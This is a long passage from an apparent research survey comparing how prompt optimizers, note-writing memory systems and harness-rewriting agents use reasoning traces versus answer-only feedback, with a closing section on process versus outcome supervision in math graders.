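No one appears to have published a rerun of ContraPrompt's ablation, but Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) ran a similar and better controlled one in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*. A small model attempts a programming problem twice, once with its thinking mode off and once with it on. If exactly one attempt is correct, GPT-5.4-mini reads the problem, the correct answer, both responses, their scores and the thinking trace, and explains why thinking helped or hurt. GPT-5.4 then condenses the explanations into a short general instruction. The small model gets no error feedback between attempts, although the attempts differ in thinking mode.

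For the ablation, Faisal and colleagues removed the thinking trace and every instruction that referred to it. They kept the same problems, correct answers, pairs of responses, scores and teacher models. They tested the resulting prompts with thinking off, on four models and four tasks. Prompts based on full traces did better in 13 of the 16 model-task combinations, by 2.9 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in five combinations; about one would be expected by chance.

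The average depends heavily on three combinations with differences of 13.0, 8.8 and 8.4 points. The other 13 average a little over one point. The largest difference came from Qwen3-4B on a task that asks which input would produce a program's given output. In the main results for that combination, the full method improved on the original prompt by only 2.0 points. If the ablation used those same results, the prompt written without traces scored about 11 points below the original. The selection step couldn't prevent this because it chose only among new prompts.

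Some of the measured benefit of traces therefore comes from avoiding bad advice. This benefit is real, but an answer-only optimizer that could keep the original prompt would have lost less. But the ablation may understate the value of reasoning, because it removes only the separate thinking trace. The teacher could still read any working that models showed in the visible response.

The average difference is about 4% of the full method's average pass rate, compared with the 16% drop in ContraPrompt. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, and Faisal and colleagues generated only one response per problem in each condition. But they held the pairs fixed and adapted the instructions, so their ablation is the better evidence that traces can help an optimizer that already has paired answers. It also suggests that the help is usually modest and occasionally large.

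### The missing controls

Four more conditions would distinguish between most of the explanations for ContraPrompt's result. Each should use the same extractor model, tree, and number of attempts.

| Control | What the extractor receives | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without feedback | Two traces at one input, both from the original prompt | The effect of feedback on the successful trace |
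| Mismatched pairs | A failed trace and a successful trace from different inputs | The value of sharing an input |
| Successful traces alone | One successful trace | The value of seeing the failure beside it |
| Text of equal length | Both answers, with other text in place of the traces | The content of the traces, apart from their length |

Existing results suggest that mismatched pairs could do surprisingly well. Koh and colleagues compared randomly chosen failures and successes with a group their method had selected for a shared pattern. The random examples raised HotPotQA accuracy by 7.6 points and the selected group raised it by 9.0, a difference of seven questions out of 500. Selected failures alone raised it by only 3.2 points. On this benchmark, including successes seems to have mattered more than matching them closely to the failures. However, this was a single run, and the useful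 edit concerned formatting, which varies little from question to question.

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) is a good model for the design. A language model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm and, after each failure, received written guidance chosen for that type of failure. This solved 85.3% of 252 initial failures within five retries, compared with 68.3% without guidance. The rate was 86.1% both with guidance from other episodes of the same task, chosen where possible for a different type of failure, and with one fixed piece of guidance per task. The 95% interval for the effect of matching guidance to the failure type runs from −6.3 to +4.8 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

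The guidance clearly helped, but Aphale and Singh found no sign that it had to fit the failure. If ContraPrompt's rules were just as good when the failed and successful traces came from different inputs, the extractor would be learning what the task generally requires rather than where a particular attempt went wrong. The traces could still be useful for learning those general requirements. Experimenters would need to match the inputs for type and difficulty, because otherwise the successful traces would tend to come from easier questions.

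*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) offers useful trace replacements for the equal-length control. It tests how traces affect a model's answers, so a prompt-optimization experiment would have to apply them to the extractor's input instead. The replacements include a random half of the steps, an unrelated trace, and a summary of the relevant evidence as long as the original trace. Two other conditions keep only the last line of the trace or remove only that line. Removing the last line from ContraPrompt's traces would show whether the extractor relies on the steps or mainly on a conclusion that restates the answer. Researchers who train model weights have already used unrelated solutions as a control.

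Input length alone probably doesn't explain ContraPrompt's 16% drop, since language models usually perform worse on longer inputs and the answer-only extractor had the shorter input. Length could still matter if an extractor writes more rules, or more specific ones, when given more text. Counting the rules from each variant would be a simple first check.

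## Notes written from several attempts at one task

ContraPrompt writes each rule from a pair of attempts. Other methods sample a larger group of attempts at one task, compare the successes with the failures, and store short written notes for later tasks. With a larger group, a model is less likely to mistake a quirk of one run for the reason it succeeded. A larger group also takes more compute, so experiments need to separate the benefit of comparing attempts from the benefit of sampling more of them.

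### Training-Free GRPO

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai et al., 2025) adapts GRPO to models whose weights stay fixed. The model makes five attempts at each training problem, and each attempt receives a reward. If all five rewards are the same, the model writes no advice, just as GRPO would learn nothing from that group. Otherwise, the model summarizes each attempt, reads the summaries alongside its current store of notes, explains why some attempts did better, and writes a short piece of advice. After each batch of problems, the model uses the new advice to add, edit or delete notes in the store, which is included in the prompt for later problems.

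The main experiment used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with a tool for running code. The model worked through 100 mathematics problems three times, which cost about $18. Cai and colleagues then tested it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, using 32 attempts per problem.

| Source of the notes | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No notes | 80.0 | 67.9 |
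| Written without any attempts | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| One attempt per problem | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Five attempts, correct answers withheld | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| Five attempts, correct answers given | 82.7 | 73.3 |

The full method gained about 4 points on average. The gain was only about 0.9 points with one attempt per problem, and about the same with five attempts when the model had to guess which were right. Comparing attempts therefore seems to help mainly when the model knows which ones succeeded. Notes written without any attempts did not help, so general advice was not enough here.

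The one-attempt version also had a fifth as many attempts to learn from. A fairer control would keep all five attempts and have the model read each one separately. No ablation replaced the summaries with final answers, so the experiment does not show how much the traces contributed.

The full method scored 3.15 points higher on average than the one-attempt version. Random variation in the test attempts gives that difference a standard error of at most 1.4 points. This error doesn't include variation in the notes themselves, because Cai and colleagues report only one score for each version.

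Without the code tool, the notes raised DeepSeek's scores by 4.0 points on the 2024 problems and 1.1 on the 2025 ones. The smaller Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and 5.9 points with the tool. On WebWalkerQA, where a model answers questions by browsing websites, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 67.8%.

The ablations on WebWalkerQA used only 51 questions. DeepSeek got 34 right without notes, 33 with notes written without attempts, 34 when the correct answers were withheld, and 35 with the full method. These results are too close to rank. Another model, QwQ-32B, went from 14 correct to 13. Cai and colleagues suggest that the method may need a capable model, but a difference of one question is hardly evidence for that.

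### What Hippo's mixed groups show

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses eight attempts per task and tests its notes mainly on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. A judge model marks each attempt as a genuine success, a success for the wrong reasons, or a failure. The same model then writes a short reflection on each attempt that was not a genuine success. It compares the full traces of the genuine successes with the diagnoses and reflections from the other attempts to write a note for later tasks. It also checks the new note against related notes in the store and adds the conditions under which each applies.

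With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average success rate rose from 64.2% without notes to 72.9% with them. Song and colleagues also grouped the tasks that received notes by the outcomes of the attempts from which the notes were written.

| Outcomes of the eight source attempts | Later tasks that received the notes | Average gain (points) | Contribution to the overall gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All failed | 183 | +3.3 | 0.80 |
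| Mostly failed | 140 | +13.0 | 2.39 |
| Four succeeded, four failed | 24 | +55.8 | 1.76 |
| Mostly succeeded | 124 | +23.0 | 3.75 |

This pattern could arise even if notes from mixed groups were no more informative than the others. Many WebArena tasks come from shared templates, with only a name or a number changed. If a model fails all eight attempts at one task, it will probably struggle with related tasks even with a good note. If it succeeds half the time, it is probably close to solving related tasks, and a small hint may be enough. Song and colleagues do not report how often the model solved each group's later tasks without notes, which would help show whether the pattern comes from the quality of the notes or the difficulty of the tasks.

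The number of independent notes may also be small. One note came from a GitLab task that the model solved in one of eight attempts. The model was given this note on four later tasks from the same series, and its successes on each rose from zero out of eight to eight out of eight. If these four tasks are in the mostly-failed group, they account for 400 of that group's 1,820 total points of gain (140 × 13.0), or 22%. The balanced group gained 1,339 points in total, equivalent to about 13 tasks going from never solved to always solved, and a few widely used notes could produce a gain of that size.

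Hippo updates its store only after all eight attempts at a task are finished, so the notes are not tested on the tasks they came from. But the later tasks are often very similar. In one case, a note from a question about storage for 11 game cards helped with one about storage for 23. There is also some evidence of broader transfer, as a note about checking the price range of Canon printers helped with a task from a different template, about price ranges for two other brands.

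Song and colleagues provide a better test of the comparison because they ran two versions on the same tasks. Both versions add notes to the store but never remove any. Success on WebArena was 64.2% without notes, 61.3% when the model summarized each attempt separately, and 70.1% when it compared the attempts. Differences in task difficulty cannot explain the gap between the two versions, but the notes may have differed in number and length.

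Comparing attempts isn't always enough to make notes useful. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes another method that writes notes from successes and failures and can compare several attempts at the same task. In Song and colleagues' tests, it scored 64.4% on WebArena with this comparison switched on, almost the same as the score without notes.

### Correct answers in the diagnoses

Some of Hippo's gain comes from correct answers rather than from the model's own attempts. On WebArena, the judge's input includes the reference answer, so its diagnosis can contain information that the traces lack.

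One task asked how much a customer had spent on food-related shopping in March 2023. All eight attempts failed, and the judge pointed out that they had omitted some related items and a share of the shipping cost. The resulting note was an instruction to include both. On a related question about home decoration, the model answered $260.69 in all eight attempts without the note and $265.69, the accepted answer, in all eight with it. The model could hardly have learned from its failed attempts alone that the benchmark's answers include shipping. On another related question, every attempt failed with or without the note.

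Reference answers do not explain all of Hippo's results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, success rose from 81.5% to 88.5% even though the judge had neither the correct fix nor the official result.

Hippo also shows how a trace can contain information that a score does not. The judge flagged 412 of 7,937 accepted WebArena attempts as right for the wrong reasons, including 345 in which the agent gave no final answer. Some tasks have "N/A" as the correct answer, and the automatic check could accept an empty response from an agent that had stopped searching too early. Two people reviewed 200 accepted attempts, and the judge agreed with them in 94% of the cases where both reached the same conclusive verdict.

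When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with plain success and failure labels, the success rate fell on all five websites, by 1.8 to 8.5 points. The average drop, weighted by the number of tasks, is about 3.6 points, or roughly 40% of Hippo's total gain. Spotting lucky successes probably contributes less than 3.6 points, because the change also removed the written diagnoses and whatever they revealed about the correct answers.

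### The first difference in behavior

*TextualRL* (Huai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific instruction to the critic, the model that reads the attempts, normally four per task. If some succeed and some fail, the critic looks for the earliest visible difference in behavior, such as a different action or a different use of the available evidence. It may propose one change to the agent's instructions, or none if it finds no plausible cause.

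Looking for the earliest difference makes sense because later differences may only be consequences of it. In the Thunderbird example, the critic should find the sixth action. But the first difference can be harmless, and the real mistake can come later. TextualRL tests the complete set of edits on separate validation tasks and keeps them only if the score improves, but it does not rerun the task from the first difference to check whether that difference caused the failure.

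When all attempts at a task succeed, the critic reads them alongside attempts at other fully solved tasks and looks for a shared behavior worth keeping. When all attempts fail, it looks for a failure shared by at least two tasks and proposes a repair. Huai and colleagues treat this repair as a hypothesis because failures alone do not show what would have worked.

The critic also records observations that do not lead to an edit, and these can narrow rules proposed elsewhere. In one run on trivia questions, one proposed rule was to shorten answers by dropping words that repeated the category in the question. On another task, keeping the full title "Dalai Lama" had worked, and the final rule made an exception for names and titles. Discarding observations that did not lead to edits lowered the average score by 1.7 points.

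With GPT-5.5 as the critic, TextualRL raised Qwen3.8-27B's average score across six benchmarks from 55.6% to 71.0%. With one attempt per training task, the average reached 68.4%, which is 83% of that gain. Two attempts gave 69.7% and eight gave 71.1%.

Training-Free GRPO kept only about a fifth of its gain with one attempt per problem. One likely reason TextualRL's result differs is that it can still compare attempts across tasks. TextualRL's benchmarks may also reward simple instructions more than AIME does. For example, one learned instruction is to copy an answer exactly from a document, and another is to write fixed values into a spreadsheet instead of formulas.

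Another ablation used the same number of attempts but did not sort them by task and outcome. The critic instead received batches of eight from the common pool, and the average fell by 1.5 points to 69.5%. This drop is probably real, because the standard deviation over three runs of the full method was only 0.26 points. The critic's instructions also changed, but the result suggests that grouping attempts by task gives a modest benefit beyond what a critic can learn from an unsorted mixture.

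The comparison with SkillOpt, which reads batches of successes and failures separately, is consistent with this. TextualRL's average was 0.9 to 3.2 points higher than SkillOpt's on the five models tested. With Qwen3.8-27B, TextualRL also used two to three times as many tokens during optimization on five of the six benchmarks.

### Successes on similar inputs

A failure can also be usefully compared with successes on similar questions, which requires only one attempt per question. Koh and colleagues tested a method of this kind on HotPotQA. A decision tree divides the training questions using features of the inputs and the model's outputs, such as the form of the answer. Each branch uses the split that best separates correct from incorrect attempts. A group with many failures might consist of long answers to questions whose answer appears in the retrieved text. The model that edits the prompt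 reads failures and successes from this group, along with the rule that defines it.

Including successes seems to protect answers that were already right. The edit based only on failures corrected 35 test answers and spoiled 19. The edit based on a random mixture of failures and successes corrected 52 and spoiled 14, much closer to the matched group's 54 corrected and 9 spoiled.

*MAGE* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its system stores corrections that a teacher model writes after failures, as well as the learner's own correct reasoning. Storing the correct reasoning along with the corrections raised scores by an average of 7.0 points across five reasoning benchmarks. That comparison did not control for the amount of stored text, and the successes and failures could come from different questions.

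Neither kind of comparison guarantees a good edit. In Koh and colleagues' experiment, a second edit was meant to keep necessary qualifiers in the answers. It corrected seven validation answers but made 36 correct ones wrong, and the method rejected it.

### When notes are ignored or misleading

A gain from adding notes does not prove that their content helped. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the notes in several systems with corrupted text, irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols. In *ReasoningBank*, removing the notes lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks, but replacing them had little effect and sometimes slightly improved the results.

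In ExpeL (2023), which gives an agent both written insights and complete successful attempts at similar tasks, replacing the attempts with unrelated ones greatly reduced performance on most tasks, while changing the insights usually made little difference. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small effect of changing the insights partly to their vagueness and partly to tasks that the model can already solve from general knowledge. This result is a strong reason to include a meaningless-text control in experiments like Hippo's, which did not have one.

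More specific notes can help or hurt substantially. In *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a model extract intermediate conclusions and dead ends from its attempts at a hard mathematics problem, then use them in new attempts at the same problem. The model had no information about which attempts were correct. One round of this raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 57.4% to 71.9%.

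A stronger model judged about 81% of the notes for these problems to be valid. Wang and colleagues then varied the share of invalid notes while keeping the total number fixed:

| Invalid notes | Accuracy (%) |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 73.8 |
| 20% | 70.1 |
| 40% | 63.5 |
| 60% | 59.5 |

Even the worst set of notes did slightly better than no notes, but it lost most of the benefit. Invalid notes probably do more harm here than in ReasoningBank because they make definite claims about the problem being solved.

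Wang and colleagues also give a simple model of the trade-off. Suppose a solution requires L intermediate conclusions, and each attempt independently finds each one with probability p. After N attempts, the probabilities of success are

- 1 − (1 − p^L)^N if every attempt starts from scratch;
- (1 − (1 − p)^N)^L if attempts share correct conclusions.

With L = 5, p = 0.5 and N = 8, separate attempts succeed about 22% of the time and sharing succeeds about 98% of the time. Suppose each attempt has a probability η of adding a harmful note, and that a single harmful note could make the whole task fail. Sharing then succeeds with a probability of at least 0.98 − 8η. This lower bound is 58% if η is 0.05. If η is 0.10, it falls to 18%, which is below the 22% for separate attempts, so sharing is no longer guaranteed to do better. Real models often recover from a bad note, and the measured losses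 are smaller than in this worst case.

Errors can also spread to other tasks. In an earlier version of Hippo, one task asked which of a user's repositories had more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the notes could see this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent received this note for three related tasks whose correct answers named actual repositories, but it returned "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each. Song and colleagues later hid the reference answer from the model writing the notes and excluded lucky successes. With a new note on how to sort the repositories by stars and check the counts, the agent succeeded in every attempt at the same three tasks.

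Bad notes can accumulate when a system never removes them. After learning from 400 programming tasks, the full version of Hippo solved 82% of 50 new tasks, compared with 66% for a version that only added notes. But when the model could repeatedly rewrite and merge old notes, its success rate on WebArena fell to 54.6%, almost ten points below its rate with no notes.

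## Meta-Harness: raw traces, summaries or scores alone

ContraPrompt, Hippo and similar methods change only the text a model reads. Rewriting the harness, the code around the model, also lets an optimizer change things such as how many times the system calls the model. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a coding agent rewrites harnesses when it can read raw execution traces, written summaries or only scores. Raw traces raised median accuracy by about 15 percentage points, a much larger effect than Faisal and colleagues found for prompts.

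### One round of the search

The search starts from a few existing harnesses. A program runs each one on a set of tasks, called the search set, and saves its source code, scores and execution traces in a folder. In each round, the coding agent looks through the folders for signs of what went wrong, then writes new harnesses. The program discards any that fail a quick check, runs the others on the search set and saves the results for the agent to read in the next round. The agent was Claude Code running Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

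The agent searches the folders with ordinary command-line tools because it cannot read everything in them. A single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, while the earlier optimizers that Lee and colleagues surveyed used at most about 30,000 tokens per step. In a run on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, the agent opened a median of 82 files per round. About 41% of them were source code, 40% were traces and 6% were scores.

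Every harness attempts the same tasks, so the folders contain many failed and successful attempts at the same input. Two such attempts may come from different harnesses, so they differ slightly from ContraPrompt's same-input pairs. This can be an advantage, because a difference between the attempts may show the effect of a code change.

### The text-classification ablation

Lee and colleagues tested the value of traces on three classification tasks. The open model GPT-OSS-120B had to predict the criminal charge from a case description (215 options), the disease from symptoms (22 options), or the class of starting material from the product of a chemical reaction (180 options). It received labelled examples one at a time, and the harness controlled which ones it saw again later. The coding agent wrote two harnesses in each of 20 rounds, making 40 candidates.

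| What the coding agent could read | Median accuracy (%) | Best accuracy (%) | Candidates that beat a prompt without examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 | 26 |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 23 |
| Code, scores and raw traces | 50.0 | 56.7 | 39 |

The median candidate with raw traces was better than the best candidate from either reduced version. Lee and colleagues conclude that access to traces is the most important part of the system and that summaries do not replace it.

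All of these accuracies come from the search set. On held-out test data, the harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the note-writing method from the financial-label experiment. They report no test scores for the two reduced versions. The search sets had only 50 to 100 examples, so the best of 40 candidates probably scored well partly by luck. Luck does not explain the gap between conditions, though, because the medians differ by as much as the best scores do (15.4 points between raw traces and scores only).

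The small number of searches is a bigger concern. Lee and colleagues don't report repeating any search, so each row seems to describe 40 candidates from a single search. Those candidates are not independent because the agent usually builds on earlier ones. One good idea in an early round can therefore raise the median. The full system matched the final accuracy of two other optimizers within its first four evaluations.

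In another of the paper's comparisons, the agent wrote each candidate from the starting harness, without feedback from earlier ones. The median score was 34.0% and the best was 44.2%. The agent that could read earlier code and scores did no better than the one with no feedback. Code and scores may have been useless on these tasks, or the best score may easily vary by three points from one search to the next. A 15-point gap would still be hard to attribute to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

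GEPA, which condenses one candidate's traces into a short reflection, reached a median of only 32.6% and a best score of 40.2% in the same comparison. Using traces is evidently not enough to match Meta-Harness, whose advantage may depend on letting the agent choose what to look up.

### A doubtful replication and a wider test

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, appear to replicate the Meta-Harness ablation. Their system also uses Claude Code to rewrite harnesses, but it rewards safe behavior and low token use as well as accuracy. On text classification, they report a best accuracy of 41.0% with scores only, 34.9% with scores and summaries, and 57.0% with full traces.

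Mukherjee and Tanjim present these figures as their own ablation, but they are probably not from an independent experiment. The simplest explanation is that they derive from Meta-Harness, so they should not count as a second confirmation. Two of them match Meta-Harness's best scores of 41.3 and 56.7 after rounding, and 34.9 is exactly Meta-Harness's median with summaries. The figures also do not fit the experiment that Mukherjee and Tanjim describe. Their search set had 50 examples, each marked right or wrong, so every score should be a multiple of 2%. Elsewhere they report a text-classification harness that reached 86% with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model they used for searching, which is hard to reconcile with a best score of 57%.

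In the same paper, Mukherjee and Tanjim report a broader ablation with a very different result. They replaced the traces with a single combined score and tested the resulting harnesses on 17 sets of tasks, using up to 12 models. Average accuracy was 63.9% without traces and 64.1% with them. On text classification, it was 71.0% without and 73.0% with them.

The average difference is near zero, but the differences on individual sets of tasks were large in both directions. Traces were associated with a gain of 8.8 points on one set of safety tasks and a loss of 10.6 points on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark. The version with traces did better on ten sets and worse on seven. All of its advantage on safety tasks comes from one of three sets, and the version without traces did slightly better on the other two, which weakens Mukherjee and Tanjim's argument that traces matter mainly for safety.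 Differences this large suggest that two searches can produce very different scores for reasons unrelated to traces, which is also a reason for caution about Meta-Harness's single searches.

Traces may have added so little because the agent already had the lessons it could have drawn from them. Mukherjee and Tanjim gave it a file for each type of task, listing promising strategies and common failures from earlier Meta-Harness runs. They write that this saves the agent from rediscovering these from traces. Removing the files made little difference on database queries and improved the result on one set of safety tasks, but the agent still had traces in those searches, and nobody tested it with both removed.

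### What a summary can leave out

Mukherjee and Tanjim suggest that a summary may conceal which call to the model caused a failure. One harness that Meta-Harness found shows how this could happen. It first prompts the model for a draft label, then retrieves examples for and against that label and prompts the model to keep or change it. Suppose the draft is "theft", which is correct, and the second call changes it to "fraud". In a summary, this might become "the model confuses theft with fraud". The coding agent could then rewrite the instructions for the first call, which was already working. The raw trace would point it to the second call, and perhaps to a misleading retrieved example.

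A summary's author has to decide what matters before anyone knows which change the agent will consider. With raw files, the agent can form a hypothesis and then search them for evidence. This is a good reason to keep the raw traces available, but it does not mean an optimizer should read them in full.

Other experiments favour well-designed summaries. In *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026), a language model revises a policy (a rule for choosing actions) after several attempts. A compact summary of all the attempts gave a higher average reward than one representative raw trace in all ten environments. The summary had an advantage because it covered more attempts and included how often they failed. But in pilot runs, giving the model every raw trace led to incoherent edits.

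*DENSE* (2026) also supports selecting and organizing the evidence. Its system extracts useful findings from an agent's earlier attempt and gives them to an agent that tries the same task again. With one model, this raised success by 7.9 points, while providing the raw history and the verifier's output raised it by only about 0.4. These gains are on repeated tasks, so they do not show that either kind of feedback would produce a better harness for new tasks. They suggest that the quality of a summary matters a great deal, and Meta-Harness tested only one kind of summary.

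### When revision history helps more

An agent that rewrites a harness can also learn from its earlier revisions and their scores. *EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this information separately from traces. Its system revises the harness of an agent that moves through simulated rooms or handles simulated objects. The system runs each revised harness on the search set and builds on it only if the success rate rises.

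The ablation used one group of navigation tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, both controlled the simulated agent and rewrote the harness. The initial harness succeeded on 60.0% of the search tasks, and the best results after optimization were as follows.

| | With revision history | Without revision history |
|---|---:|---:|
| With traces | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Without traces | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Unlike ContraPrompt's ablations, this experiment covers all four combinations of with and without traces and with and without the revision history. Adding traces raised success by 3.3 points without the history and by 6.7 points with it. Adding the history raised success by 6.7 points without traces and by 10.0 points with them. The history helped more than traces, and the two together worked best.

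The ranking appears to rest on only 30 search tasks, since every score in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth. If so, the four conditions solved 23, 21, 20 and 19 of them, and history alone beat traces alone by one task. Even the 13.4-point gap between the full system and the score alone has a standard error of about 12 points if the results are treated as independent samples. Lee, Kim and colleagues report no held-out scores for the reduced versions, so the experiment's design is more useful than its evidence about which source matters more.

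Both reduced versions of Meta-Harness kept the earlier code and scores, so they correspond to EMHO's condition with history but no traces. Adding traces to these baselines gained about 15 points in Meta-Harness and 6.7 in EMHO. The optimizers may account for some of the difference, since EMHO's 27-billion-parameter model is probably worse than Meta-Harness's Opus 4.6 at finding the useful parts of a long record.

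In Meta-Harness's log from TerminalBench-2, the first two candidates each combined a plausible bug fix with new instructions to clean up files, and the success rate fell from 64.4% to 58.9% and 57.8%. The coding agent noticed that both candidates shared the new instructions and removed them, and the rate recovered to 63.3%. The agent could have identified the shared change from the code and scores alone, but it needed evidence of what had happened during the tasks to explain the harm. It concluded that the instructions had led the model to delete things it still needed.

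A detailed diagnosis did not guarantee a better harness. The coding agent found cases in which the model had effectively solved a task but then spent another 30 to 60 steps checking its work, because each check reset a flag that marked the task as complete. Removing the lines that reset the flag lowered the score. After six failed revisions, the coding agent left the existing control code alone and added a list of the available files, programming languages and tools to the start of the prompt, which produced the best candidate so far. The log contains the coding agent's own explanations, so it is only suggestive evidence of what caused each decision.

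### How much comes from written reasoning

An execution trace contains much more than a model's reasoning. *TTHE* (2026), another method for rewriting harnesses, records the prompts sent to the model, its responses, tool calls and their results, program output, error messages and the program's state as it runs. Meta-Harness's traces also include prompts, tool calls, model outputs and changes to the stored state. Comparing such traces with scores alone therefore tests the value of the whole record.

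Final answers are part of that record. With only code and scores, the coding agent in Meta-Harness could see that a harness had done badly on criminal charges, but probably not which charges the model had confused. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore come from seeing the wrong labels beside the correct ones, which is answer-level feedback. ContraPrompt's answer-only extractor, by contrast, could still compare the two answers. Testing Meta-Harness with code, scores and predicted labels would separate the value of the answers from the value of the rest of the record.

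The traces also show the coding agent what the tasks look like. *AT-AT* suggests that past traces may help an optimizer learn about an unfamiliar domain, as well as show how its tools fail. Successful attempts or a list of example questions might be enough to teach it about the domain.

The selected classification harness is consistent with a large role for these other parts. It lists every valid label, shows the most relevant stored example for each, and places similar examples with different labels side by side. It scored 45% on criminal charges, against 29% for ACE. An agent could plausibly have reached this design from the prompts and the wrong labels, without any of the classifier's reasoning. The coding agent's useful discoveries on TerminalBench-2 also concerned things visible in commands and program state, such as repeated checks and time spent finding out which tools were installed.

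In EMHO, one of the main improvements came from the simulator's reports that a movement was blocked. When this happens, the revised harness cancels the rest of the plan, avoids the blocked direction and makes a new plan from the current view. The model's written plans can also help, for instance by revealing that it keeps proposing the same failed approach, but the ablation removed the plans and the simulator's reports together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the plans.

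None of these experiments isolates the effect of written reasoning. An experimenter could test it by having the coding agent run several independent searches with the full saved files and several with only the reasoning deleted, leaving the prompts, answers, actions, tool results and program state intact. Until someone does this, Meta-Harness's 15 points are much better evidence for keeping detailed records of a program's behavior than for the value of the model's written reasoning.

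## Grading each step or only the answer

Before prompt optimizers read traces, researchers who trained models on mathematics faced a similar choice between grading only the final answer of each solution (outcome supervision) and grading every step (process supervision). Many of them used these grades to train a second model, called a grader or reward model, to score new solutions. A grader trained on step labels and one trained only on final-answer labels both read the whole solution, so comparing them tests the value of step labels, not the value of seeing the trace.

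### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the process-based version, a 70-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce solutions written by people. In the outcome-based version, the same model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer. Both versions then answered test questions by majority vote.

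| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human-written steps | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |

With 1,319 test questions, the difference in final answers is smaller than its standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference in reasoning is larger, although it rests on 200 correct answers per model and the raters often disagreed. The rates of faulty reasoning were 4.8% and 7.9% when a fault counted only if both raters saw it, and 18.0% and 31.7% when one rater was enough. In one faulty solution, the model multiplied by two because "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer.

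That experiment also changed who wrote the training solutions. For a closer comparison, Uesato and colleagues took the model trained on human solutions and used each kind of grader to choose among its outputs. With the step-trained grader, 14.1% of final answers were wrong, and 3.5% of the correct ones had faulty steps. With the answer-trained grader, the figures were 14.8% and 4.4%. These differences are too small to show which grader is better.

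One reason may be that the answer-trained grader had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a grader can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. Labels on final answers can therefore teach a model to use the content of a trace. The step-trained grader also had only 1,560 labelled solutions and started from the answer-trained grader's weights, which would make the two more alike.

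*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used far more step labels and harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. A grader trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems.

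The labelling stopped at the first mistake, so step labels add nothing to an accurate verdict on the whole solution except the location of that mistake, if there is one.

The large step-trained and answer-trained graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues compared smaller graders trained on the same solutions. Some learned from the large step-trained grader's labels for each step, some from its single verdict on each solution, and some from final-answer checks. Step labels worked best at every amount of data, from one to 200 solutions per problem. This is good evidence that it helps to know where a trace goes wrong, not just that it did. The single verdicts also beat the answer checks, which give credit to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

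The large graders also chose among 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The step-trained grader picked a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, the answer-trained grader for 63.8% and majority voting for 61.3%. The gap between the graders is about 21 questions, or roughly two standard errors if we treat their scores as independent.

Lightman and colleagues think the amount of labelling explains why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference. In their own data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of answer labels. They also never used the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions. A grader that picks good solutions may not be useful for training, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) warns that a grader's accuracy doesn't fully predict its usefulness.

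### Valuing a step without human labels

Human step labels are expensive, but a program can estimate the value of a step by having a model finish the solution many times from that point. The prefix success rate after t steps is

V(t) = correct completions from the first t steps / all completions from the first t steps.

Suppose a problem asks for a distance in kilometres, and the first three steps correctly find that it is 60 miles. The model completes the solution eight times from there and gets the right answer, 97, in six of them. The fourth step gives the distance as 60 kilometres. When the model completes the solution eight times from this step, only one completion corrects the error and reaches 97. The success rate falls from 0.75 to 0.125, so the fourth step receives a value of −0.625.

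Eight completions give only a rough estimate. If a step had no effect, a difference as large as 6 to 1 would still occur about 4% of the time, and the more steps a solution has, the more likely a false alarm becomes.

The changes in success rate along a complete trace add up to r − V(0), where r is the final reward and V(0) is the success rate before the first step. If the model normally succeeds on half its attempts at a problem and this one fails, the changes total −0.5. The method therefore distributes an answer-level reward over the steps. It restarts the model from points in the trace without interpreting the trace's contents. A grader trained on the resulting values does take the steps as input, and it can score new solutions without further completions.

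*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used eight completions per step to train such a grader but, for convenience, recorded only whether any of them succeeded. The prefix with six successes and the prefix with one therefore receive the same label, so the labels don't reveal the mistake in the example.

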